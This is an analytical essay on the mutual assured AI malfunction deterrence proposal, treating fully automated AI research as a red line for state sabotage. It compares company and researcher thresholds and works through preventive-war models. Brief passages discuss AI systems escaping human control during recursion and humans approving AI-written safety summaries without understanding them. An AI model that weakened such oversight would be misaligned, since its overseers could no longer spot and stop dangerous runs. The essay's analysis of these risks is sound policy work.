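# Intelligence recursion as a red line in mutual-deterrence proposals for AI

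## The proposal and the deterrence theory behind it

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for keeping the peace between states that compete to build very powerful AI. A state that sought dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that expectation is supposed to deter it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced MAIM in March 2025. The paper's clearest example of grounds for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI.

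The claim about recursion became firmer over the following months. The paper referred more broadly to destabilizing AI projects and listed fully autonomous AI research in an appendix of critical capabilities, beside advanced cyberattack and expert-level virology. Hendrycks then posted on X that a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research was an example of a red line. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, quotes that post in *Refining MAIM* (2025). By September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) wrote in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that if a rival had such a fleet at work, "disruption would clearly be warranted".

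The idea of attacking a datacenter to stop dangerous AI predates MAIM. Abecassis points to a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with signatories willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike. Such a strike would enforce an agreement, whereas MAIM in its simplest form needs no agreement because each state acts to protect itself.

### Why a rival's success and its failure both threaten

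The three authors use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that if only one state had it, that state would invent new weapons quickly. They think its lasting ability to develop and field breakthroughs quickly would matter more than any single weapon. In the Lawfare podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave two examples: AI that makes the oceans transparent, so that nuclear submarines can no longer hide, and a missile defence good enough to weaken an enemy's retaliation. Either could undo the protection that nuclear weapons now give the states that have them.

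A promise not to use such power would not reassure rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful intent. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among five catastrophic risks from AI. They say the incentive to fight is particularly plausible when a rival will not or cannot credibly commit in advance not to dominate others.

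The leading state could also lose control of its AI, which would give even its allies reason for alarm. During a recursion, AI systems would have broad licence to design their successors with very little human oversight, so Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as a likely route to loss of control as well as to dominance. The authors addressed both dangers in a TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published the week of the paper's release, arguing that if China came close to a self-improving superintelligence, American security would be in danger "regardless of whether Beijing could maintain control". They expected Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to reason the same way about an American project.

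The fear of domination depends on a gap between the leader and everyone else, and critics doubt that the gap will be large. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney estimated in April 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous difference in capability. This is the main reason their argument centers on recursion rather than some other advance. The fear of lost control does not depend on a gap, because an AI that nobody controls would endanger rivals no matter how close behind they were.

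Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, reduces the deterrence argument to three premises in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treating the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur for simplicity. The first is that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that this expectation leads China to attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. The third is that the United States then backs down instead of risking a world war. Delaney gives these premises probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each conditional on the ones before it, and multiplies them to get a roughly 25 per cent chance that all three hold.

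Delaney presents that 25 per cent as the chance that sabotage and the threat of it slow AI development by at least six months. But the second premise already includes a six-month delay, so the numbers suggest a 42 per cent chance that sabotage causes such a delay, and a 25 per cent chance that it also works as a deterrent and Washington gives way.

### What the authors want beside deterrence, and what they reject

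Besides deterrence, the strategy has two other parts, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced AI chips and the most capable models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for governments to treat chips more like uranium, with tight records of where they go and built-in limits on what they can do. Competitiveness means strengthening a country's position, above all by making more AI chips at home, since the United States depends on Taiwan for them.

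These parts support the deterrence plan. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that mutual restraint makes sense only if few actors are at the frontier. They also separate the dangers that call for deterrence from those that don't. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that an AI with expert-level virology would probably not give one superpower a reason to sabotage another. It would add little to a superpower's strength but a great deal to a terrorist's, so Washington and Beijing share an interest in containing it. An intelligence recursion threatens the balance between the superpowers, so it falls under deterrence.

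The authors reject a voluntary moratorium because nothing would enforce it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would not accept a halt without a robust way to detect and deny violations, and Hendrycks does not expect AI companies to stop voluntarily either. MAIM's defenders do hope to delay a destabilizing superintelligence for some years, and they see the threat of sabotage as the enforcement that a voluntary moratorium lacks.

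They also oppose a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the American government set up such a programme to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Hendrycks argued against the idea in the Lawfare interview, saying that the American lead had become too thin to rely on and that nobody could keep the project secret. Satellites would spot a trillion-dollar datacenter in the desert, he said, and people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. He called the plan "extremely escalatory" because rivals would see an open attempt at a monopoly on power and respond to it.

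Mowshowitz thinks this is too pessimistic. States have seldom launched strikes to stop a rival's weapons programme, even when a strike would have made strategic sense, and a successful strike does not always lead to a wider war. Mowshowitz still considers an all-out race unwise. The disagreement is about how certain it is that racing would provoke an attack.

### How deterrence works

Deterrence means that one party, the deterrer, dissuades another, the deterred, from an act by making the act less attractive. The deterrer draws a red line, which marks the point at which it will respond, and makes a threat, which is a commitment to penalize anyone who crosses the line. Abecassis gives the example of Taiwan, where the United States wants to keep China from launching a large-scale attack. The start of such an attack is the implicit red line. The threat includes possible military intervention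 and severe economic penalties, although Washington is deliberately vague about what it would do.

A threat has to be credible. The other side must believe that the deterrer has the technical capability to carry it out, and the will to do so even though that usually hurts the deterrer too.

Threats also differ in how they deter. Deterrence by denial makes the unwanted act likely to fail. The standard example is arming an ally so that it can resist invasion. Deterrence by punishment makes the actor worse off even if the act succeeds, as economic sanctions do. MAIM begins as denial, since the saboteur attacks the AI project itself. It becomes punishment if the saboteur climbs an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly harsh responses, and reaches targets unrelated to AI.

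Under MAIM, a state strikes its rival before the rival has attacked anyone. Strategists distinguish two kinds of early attack: a preemptive attack forestalls an assault that the attacker believes is imminent, while a preventive attack stops a rival from becoming stronger later, when no assault is imminent. It is much easier to justify a preemptive attack as self-defence than to justify attacking a country for what it may become.

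MAIM's proponents use both "prevention" and "preemption" for the same act of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote of "preventive sabotage" in the abstract of their paper, while Hendrycks and Khoja speak of preemption and compare it with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. By the strict definitions, the Iranian case looks like prevention, because the target was a programme that might produce a weapon, not a weapon about to be fired. Sabotaging a recursion looks similar, because the saboteur acts on a forecast of where research will lead.

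Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, that states will see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, and that disrupting the project can therefore be proportionate self-defence. This argument depends largely on the threat being imminent, which is a reasonable description if superintelligence would follow within weeks of the start of a recursion. If it would take years, sabotage would amount to preventive war.

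Abecassis, drawing on the deterrence scholar Michael Mazarr, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. Applied to a red line at recursion, they run as follows:

1. The deterred state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. For AI, this means that no route to a destabilizing superintelligence avoids fully automated research.
2. The deterrer can monitor the line, and so can tell when a rival has crossed it.
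3. The deterrer can communicate the line clearly.
4. The deterrer's capability is credible: the other side believes that sabotage would work.
5. The deterrer's will is credible: the other side believes that the deterrer would go through with it.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the net gain that the deterred state expects from going ahead.
7. The deterred state responds to costs and benefits. It need not be perfectly rational, but it must take them into account.

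In the Taiwan example, the United States deters China, but in MAIM each country deters the other, so the conditions have to hold in both directions. Each must be able to watch the other's laboratories and must believe that the other would act.

### Retaliation and early disruption

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he used the acronym largely as an allusion. Under MAD, the established nuclear powers may keep their warheads and the response comes only after one of them fires, whereas building dangerous AI is enough to trigger a response under MAIM.

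The nuclear side of the comparison has a simple mathematical form, which appears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Let V be what a country would gain from a successful first strike, and π the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate. Let D be the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the upfront cost of acting. The country is indifferent between striking and waiting when

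πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, which gives V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

A state strikes only if the prize is worth more than V*. With D set at 100 and I at 1, in arbitrary units, V* is about 12 if the strike has a 90 per cent chance (π) of disarming the enemy, and 910 if the chance is 10 per cent. Submarines and other forces that can survive a first strike push π towards zero and raise the required prize above anything a war could win, so both sides wait and can do so safely.

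In the same model of a race to AGI, any check on the leader has to come early. If the leader succeeds, it dominates the follower in every domain, and the follower has nothing left to retaliate with. The follower is also ruined if the leader fails to align its AI, meaning that the system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

That conclusion holds only if the leader's dominance is complete. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, the follower can still retaliate, and the argument for sabotage depends mostly on the fear of lost control.

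Wildeford and Delaney credit the success of MAD to seven features. A nuclear launch crosses an unmistakable line. The victim can see the missiles coming and knows who sent them. Its forces survive the first strike, and its counterattack gets through. Warheads do not easily escape their owners' control, and everyone understands all of this beforehand. They think MAIM lacks a clear line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and they consider the other three uncertain.

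Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection applies the standards of retaliation to MAIM. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's project when it found the project threatening, before any attack, so its forces would not need to survive a first strike. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody learns who did it. They are right about the first strike, but their point about attribution is weaker because they also want states to use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A government that cannot tell who sabotaged its training run does not know whose line it crossed or whom to negotiate with.

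Acting early also changes the consequences of a mistake. A state that sabotages an AI project acts on a judgement about what its rival's research might produce, whereas a nuclear power that waits for an attack before retaliating needs no such judgement. If the saboteur's intelligence is wrong, it has attacked a country that was doing nothing unusual.

### A forecast or a recommendation

Readers disagreed about whether *Superintelligence Strategy* was predicting sabotage or recommending that states prepare for it. Wildeford and Delaney accused the paper of blurring the two. A commenter on their essay defended the paper but conceded that it "could have been clearer", and then separated the claims. The paper's descriptive claim is that large AI projects are open to surveillance and sabotage, and that states have reason to exploit this when a rival pulls far ahead or seems likely to lose control.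 Its recommendation is that states preserve this mutual vulnerability even as technology makes AI projects easier to hide or protect. Delaney later concluded that the paper had defended both claims.

The authors predicted in TIME that MAIM would become "the default regime", and in the next paragraph they wrote that the United States "must make clear" that destabilizing projects would provoke retaliation. Hendrycks was more cautious with Frazier and colleagues, saying that he was describing "where the world might be at later" and that he did not think China had yet considered the idea.

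The forecast is the weaker of the two claims. Mowshowitz points out that MAIM would arise by default only if every major player took superintelligence seriously and was confident that a rival did too, that the rival would act to stop a bid for it, and that the action would either succeed or escalate to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, likewise find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's ostensibly harmless activity. They add, in the proposal's favour, that an attack would be especially likely if the rival's leading AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in capability.

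Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of the recommendation does not depend on the forecast being exact. They argue that the race to superintelligence creates the urge to sabotage, which would exist even if nobody had written about MAIM. They say agreed inspections, graduated responses and talks about red lines would make that urge less dangerous. This defence is reasonable, but it assumes that states will feel the urge strongly enough for it to need managing.

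The practical advice depends on the answer. Delaney notes that a government that wants MAIM to work should build its datacenters in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see what it is doing. A government that prefers to race should harden its datacenters and promise severe retaliation for any attack on them. If the red line at recursion is a forecast, it is a guess about when Beijing or Washington would strike, and it may be wrong. Governments could choose to draw the line somewhere else if it is a recommendation.

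## What counts as an intelligence recursion

Following *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and Khoja define an intelligence recursion as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. The definition describes a possible future clearly enough, but it leaves much unclear as a line whose crossing would justify sabotage, most importantly what "fully" means in laboratories where AI already does a large share of the work.

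### From Turing to the 2025 definition

In a 1951 lecture the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, described how this could happen. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the later term, recursive self-improvement (RSI).

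People now use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for two different things, which the post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* labels easy and hard RSI. In easy RSI, AI becomes good enough at research to replace human researchers and develop other, better AI. In hard RSI, an AI rewrites itself to run more efficiently while keeping its memories and goals. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, would reserve the term for an AI that modifies itself directly and can see how it works inside. Lermen points out that an AI might realise its working memory is too small for good research without knowing how to enlarge it.

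An intelligence recursion is easy RSI on a large scale. A population of AI systems that do AI research builds the next generation, which takes over the research and builds the one after. This is a less remote prospect than hard RSI because the systems only have to do human researchers' jobs, not understand their own workings better than those researchers do now. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes AI that designs better AI as an idea that was abstract and futuristic until recently, but now seems plausible because of what frontier systems can do in programming, mathematics and long stretches of independent work. The paper also argues that there are no clear frameworks yet for thinking about the likely outcomes.

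An intelligence recursion need not become an intelligence explosion. Each round might bring a smaller gain than the last, and progress might level off well short of superintelligence. A state that attacked at the start of a recursion would be acting before anyone could know how far it would go.

### Why a million researchers might bring only a tenfold speedup

*Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates the idea with a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Running 10,000 copies would, in theory, give a lab the labour of a million researchers. In the paper's example, the overall speedup is only ten times, which would still fit a decade of AI progress into one year.

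The gap between a million and ten is easier to understand once we notice how much of research is waiting. A large training run takes weeks or months however fast the researchers think. Suppose that people's own work accounts for 90 per cent of the time a project takes, and that the other 10 per cent goes on runs that nobody can hurry. Even if AI did the people's share instantly, the project would still take a tenth as long as before. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor k, the overall speedup is

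S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

When p is 0.9, making the researchers' work a thousand times faster gives an overall speedup of 9.9, and making it a million times faster gives just under 10, so after a certain point adding more researchers makes almost no difference.

The copies would also have to share the lab's chips, so each could run only a few experiments. And 10,000 copies of one model may well have many of the same ideas.

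Chips limit the speedup in another way, because AI improves partly through using more of them. Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives an example. If a developer triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, it achieves a ninefold "effective scaleup". To double the rate of progress, it must fit two such years into one, which requires an 81-fold scaleup.

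If computing power still only triples that year, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. With the same growth in computing power, a tenfold speedup would require nineteen years of algorithmic progress in one year, which would be a lot even for a million researchers.

### Capability, activity or outcome

A government that wanted to forbid recursion could draw the line at a capability, an activity or an outcome. The choice affects who would cross the line and when.

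A capability line would forbid any model able to do AI research, whether or not anyone used it that way. It would give the earliest warning but also restrict developers with no interest in recursion. Abecassis at MIRI argues that frontier models improve broadly, so one built to be the best at programming will probably be better at AI development as well. A company could cross the line by releasing a better coding assistant. It could also cross the line without knowing, since developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do and often extend its abilities after training by giving it better tools.

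An activity line would forbid having a fleet of AIs develop their successors without human involvement. States could still build very capable models and use them as assistants, and crossing the line would require a deliberate decision. But a lab that already had the models could cross it quickly, leaving little time to respond. Abecassis objects that responding to the deployment of such systems is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". An activity line might also prohibit a fleet whose research made no progress, while allowing a lab that kept a few people involved but moved as fast as a fully automated one.

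A red line defined by an outcome, such as a doubling in the pace of AI progress, would be closer to what rivals fear. A lab could not avoid crossing it by keeping a few staff in the process. But nobody could measure the acceleration until it had happened, and measuring it would require agreement on how fast progress would otherwise have been. Someone would then have to work out the cause, because more chips or staff would also speed up progress.

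The appendix of critical capabilities in *Superintelligence Strategy* allowed for a red line defined by what an AI can do. Hendrycks has since defined the line by an activity instead. The post on X and the later essay both describe a fleet of AIs already at work, and Hendrycks and Khoja call recursion "a specific activity worth deterring". They agree with critics that a threshold such as "AGI" would be vacuous.

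For this strategy, it is sensible to draw the red line at an activity rather than a capability. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to stay competitive in AI, and ordinary commercial progress would soon cross a capability line and become grounds for attack. The size of the prohibited group of AIs is still unsettled. It is "thousands" in the post and "huge" in the essay. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think deterrence needs such precision, and they point out that courts manage with deliberately loose words such as "reasonable". The comparison is only partly reassuring, because two rival governments have no court to settle a dispute over what such a word covers.

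### How AI companies define the threshold

AI companies have set their own thresholds for when their models need stronger safeguards. These are the most developed attempts to define research automation in testable terms, although nobody proposes a military strike on a company for crossing one.

Anthropic (2026) describes the changes to its threshold on its policy page. In March 2025 the company separated the ability to automate entry-level AI research from the ability to accelerate progress dramatically. By February 2026 it found the lower level hard to rule out with confidence, and said the judgement had become more subjective than it would like. It rewrote the policy that month, and in April it clarified that "doubling" referred to the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity.

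The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has two tests, and meeting either is enough. The capability test is whether the company's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The outcome test is whether Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" compared with the fastest extended period before AI contributed much to the research, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic's reasoning resembles the argument for MAIM, since it wants to catch automation in fields where fast progress could bring "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power".

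In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, which bases the finding on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had published a safety document stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. Counting expected acceleration is prudent in a safety policy because it brings precautions forward. But if a rival government treated the same threshold as a red line, a forecast in a financial filing would give it grounds for sabotage.

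The episode also shows how hard it is to measure an outcome, even from inside the company. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speedup was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in the private version that it might plausibly be above two, and that the outside evaluator METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later estimated roughly double the earlier pace, with a range from about 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to show whether a line at two has been crossed. METR had extensive access to the company's private data, yet its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the evidence as open to several interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of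 what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used similar tests. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework reserves its highest level of AI self-improvement for either a superhuman AI research scientist or a speedup, sustained for several months, that produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one level for AI that substantially accelerates progress beyond historical rates, and another for AI that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost. The thresholds based on the pace of progress range from a doubling at Anthropic to a fivefold speedup at OpenAI, while the illustration in *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes a tenfold speedup.

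All three companies base their thresholds on what their models could do or how fast progress has become. None bases its threshold on whether a fleet is working without people, which is the activity Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter. A government that read a company's announcement would learn that the company had reached its own threshold, but not whether a recursion had begun.

The recommended responses also differ. Anthropic recommends that developers who reach its threshold be secure enough to stop even the best-resourced states from stealing their models. Under the MAIM proposal, states should avoid hardening their projects against sabotage in ways that rivals would see as escalation. Defences against theft and sabotage are not identical, but much of what keeps foreign intruders out of a lab's computers protects against both.

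### Thresholds from outside the companies

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) offers definitions from an international team that included researchers from Redwood Research in the United States and from Fudan University, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab in China. Its proposals came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. The paper is therefore useful evidence on whether Americans and Chinese could agree on wording.

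The first threshold is the point at which AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". A lab has reached it if giving up AI agents for its software research would hurt productivity more than laying off half of its researchers and software engineers. This test measures dependence on AI, so a lab can meet the threshold while still employing a large human staff.

The second threshold is a capability: AI agents that can improve rapidly to catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help. Clymer and colleagues put rough numbers on each part:

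- "rapidly" means within about a year;
- catastrophic capabilities are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people;
- "little compute" is less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training;
- "little human assistance" is no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

This threshold is closer than the company thresholds to what would alarm a rival state, because it ties automated research to the harm that might follow. Clymer and colleagues also allow that nobody may ever cross it, if easy improvements in software do not compound. They call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". So experts from the two countries agreed on wording to guide safety work, which is easier to agree on than wording to justify an attack.

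In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, announced a project on recursive self-improvement (RSI) in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), with an $875,000 grant and the Future of Life Institute as partner. IST defines RSI as an AI system improving its own architecture, training process or code enough to become "meaningfully more capable", then using the improved version to make further improvements. It expects RSI to emerge gradually and sees no consensus on which signals should prompt closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, which opens the project's series, asks how to distinguish RSI from routine AI development and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

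In July, the Chinese commentary *当AI开始自己造自己* (Huxiu, 2026), or "When AI Starts to Build Itself", had already proposed an answer that sorts AI research into five levels. The lowest is ordinary assistance, which needs no special rules. The next three are automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal, AI that proposes its own hypotheses and alters its own structure, and AI that carries out most of the research process. The highest is full recursive self-improvement, where unsupervised development would in principle be banned. The commentary also proposes dividing the work so that no single system could both make a change and judge whether it was an improvement.

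### A lab where a person approves each training run

The differences matter most for labs close to the red line. In a hypothetical lab of this kind, AI proposes every experiment, writes the code and runs it, while a person approves each training run. In September 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reported an OpenAI employee's account of AI running experiments under human direction. The hypothetical lab goes a step further because AI also supplies the direction.

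| Definition | What it tests | Has the lab crossed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Khoja | Activity | No, if approval counts as human involvement |
| Anthropic, replacement test | Capability | Probably, if the AI is cheap enough |
| Anthropic, doubling test | Outcome | Only if progress has doubled or soon will |
| OpenAI, 2025 top level | Capability or outcome | Only if the AI is superhuman or progress is five times as fast |
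| Google DeepMind, 2025 replacement level | Capability | Probably, at comparable cost |
| Clymer and colleagues, first threshold | Dependence on AI | Yes |
| Clymer and colleagues, second threshold | Capability | Only if the AI could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly and cheaply |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Process | Yes, if each improved model helps build the next |
| Huxiu | Degree of automation | Level four of five |

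On a literal reading, a single approver keeps the lab on the permitted side of Hendrycks and Khoja's line. A narrow definition has some merit when the penalty is an attack, since a broad one could turn ordinary research into a cause of war. But the approver does little to reduce the dangers the line is meant to prevent. Suppose each training run takes four weeks and approval takes one day. Removing the person would shorten the cycle from 29 days to 28, a speedup of less than 4 per cent. A rival worried about falling behind would have almost as much to fear from this lab as from a fully autonomous one.

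Whether the approver lowers the risk of losing control depends on what that person understands. In 2024, a group of international scientists called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems "without explicit human approval and assistance". The lab has approval but arguably lacks assistance, because no human contributes to the research. If so, it would break the scientists' rule but not Hendrycks and Khoja's. Clymer and colleagues cite the scientists' proposal and note that it remains unclear what counts as meaningful approval.

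Their recommendations suggest what those criteria might be. Developers should fully understand how their systems are trained and tested, and should not let AI judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. An approver who meets that standard can spot a dangerous run and stop it, which someone who reads an AI-written summary and signs is very unlikely to do.

A better definition could be based on how much a lab would lose without its people, rather than how much it would lose without its AI agents, as in Clymer and colleagues' first threshold. If the person who approves runs could leave and the same runs would go ahead on nearly the same schedule, the research is autonomous for any purpose a rival cares about. If the approver regularly rejects runs or sends them back with changes, people are still deciding what the lab builds.

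## Why a state might attack before its rival grows stronger

A government would need a reason to attack over research that had not yet harmed anyone, whichever definition of recursion it adopted. One reason comes from the theory of preventive war, whose standard modern version is in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

Fearon asked why states fight at all, since war destroys things that both sides value and there should always be a settlement that leaves both better off. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, gives the example of a strong country with an 80 per cent chance of defeating a weak one. If the strong country received about 80 per cent of whatever they were disputing, each country would get what it could expect from a war without the destruction.

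States can misjudge each other and so miss such settlements, because each knows its own strength best and has reasons to bluff. Even states that understand each other perfectly may be unable to rely on a deal, because no higher authority will enforce it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and explains preventive war as one result of it. A rising country can promise to keep its demands modest, but once it is stronger it will gain by asking for more. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while the odds are still good.

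A state may attack a rising rival even if neither country wants conquest. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. German leaders risked a general war in 1914 partly because Russian power was growing. Even without attacking Germany or Austria-Hungary, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, which the Austrians feared would destabilize their empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

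The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. Suppose war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present. By Powell's formula, the declining state fights if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 11 percentage points in one step. The same fall spread over many steps need not lead to war, because at each step the rising state can still make an offer worth accepting. Hendrycks and Khoja's case for singling out recursion fits this result, since they expect recursion to turn a gradual change in the balance of power into a sudden one.

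### A worked example

Fearon's model has a rising country, A, and a declining one, B. In every period, A proposes how to divide a stake of size 1, and B either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole stake from then on. A would win a war now with probability p₁ and a war in any later period with probability p₂. War reduces B's payoff by c, and B values each period's stake at a fraction δ of the one before.

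If B fights now, it can expect

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c.

If B waits, A will be stronger next period and will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, which is a share of p₂ + c(1 − δ). A can try to buy peace in the meantime, but the most it can give B today is the whole of today's stake. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ[1 − p₂ − c(1 − δ)]/(1 − δ).

B attacks if fighting is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both expressions by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives Fearon's condition:

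δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

If δ is 0.9, owning every stake forever is worth 10. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning today and war reduces B's payoff by one stake. Fighting now is then worth 5 − 1 = 4 to B. If the odds were going to stay even, waiting would be worth up to 4.6, so B would keep the peace. B attacks if p₂, A's later chance of winning, is above 0.567, which means B's own chance is due to fall by more than about 7 percentage points. At that threshold, A would take two-thirds of every later stake, and waiting would be worth 1 today plus 3 afterwards to B, the same as fighting.

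| Cost of war to B, in stakes | Fall in B's chance of winning that justifies attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 6.7 points |
| 2 | more than 7.8 points |
| 3 | more than 8.9 points |
| 4 or more | no fall is large enough |

The threshold rises slowly with the cost of war, c, and then disappears because A cannot demand more than the whole stake. If B waits, its worst outcome is one stake today and nothing afterwards, which is worth 1, while fighting is worth 5 − c. Once c reaches 4, B does at least as well by giving way, however strong A is about to become.

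That ceiling assumes that B can lose only its share of the stakes, which may not be true of superintelligence. A government might think domination much worse than that, because it could mean the end of the government or of the country. Suppose that B would lose a further 10 if dominated, and that domination is certain if B waits or if it loses a war now. Waiting is then worth 1 − 10 = −9. Fighting is worth 5 − c, less an even chance of losing 10, which comes to −c. B now attacks whenever c is below 9, where the previous limit was 4.

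The attacks in MAIM are also meant to be much smaller than a war in which the winner takes everything. If a war between nuclear powers would cause losses worth 20 times what is at stake, none of the calculations above would justify starting one. But a covert attack with a one-in-twenty chance of leading to that war has an expected loss equal to what is at stake, plus the cost of the operation itself. The danger of nuclear war therefore does not rule out sabotage. The saboteur would also gain less, since damaging a project does not settle the contest as victory does in Fearon's model.

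Powell describes another motive for attack, which would exist even if the balance of power stayed the same. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may prefer to try to remove the threat once if that costs less than guarding against it indefinitely. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, spending 0.15 of a stake in every period adds up to 1.5 stakes, more than a war that costs one stake and is sure to succeed. A government that expected to have to match a richer rival's AI spending indefinitely might reason this way.

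### When the shift is only suspected

In Fearon's model, B knows exactly how strong A will become, but no government would know that about a rival's AI research. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied this kind of uncertainty in *Known Unknowns* (2014), where power shifts because one state decides to build a weapon, and its rival may not detect the programme. If the rival is sure to detect it, the threat of attack makes the programme pointless and there is no war. If the programme might go undetected, the first state is tempted to finish it in secret, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

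In the worked example, B might attack even if it thought A had probably not begun a recursion. Suppose that the cost of war is still one stake and that a recursion would make A certain to win. Waiting is then worth 1 to B if A has begun a recursion and up to 4.6 if it has not, while fighting is worth 4 either way. B therefore does better by attacking once it puts the chance of a recursion above one in six. If B expected a recursion to raise A's chance of winning only to 70 per cent, it would need to put that chance at one in three or more.

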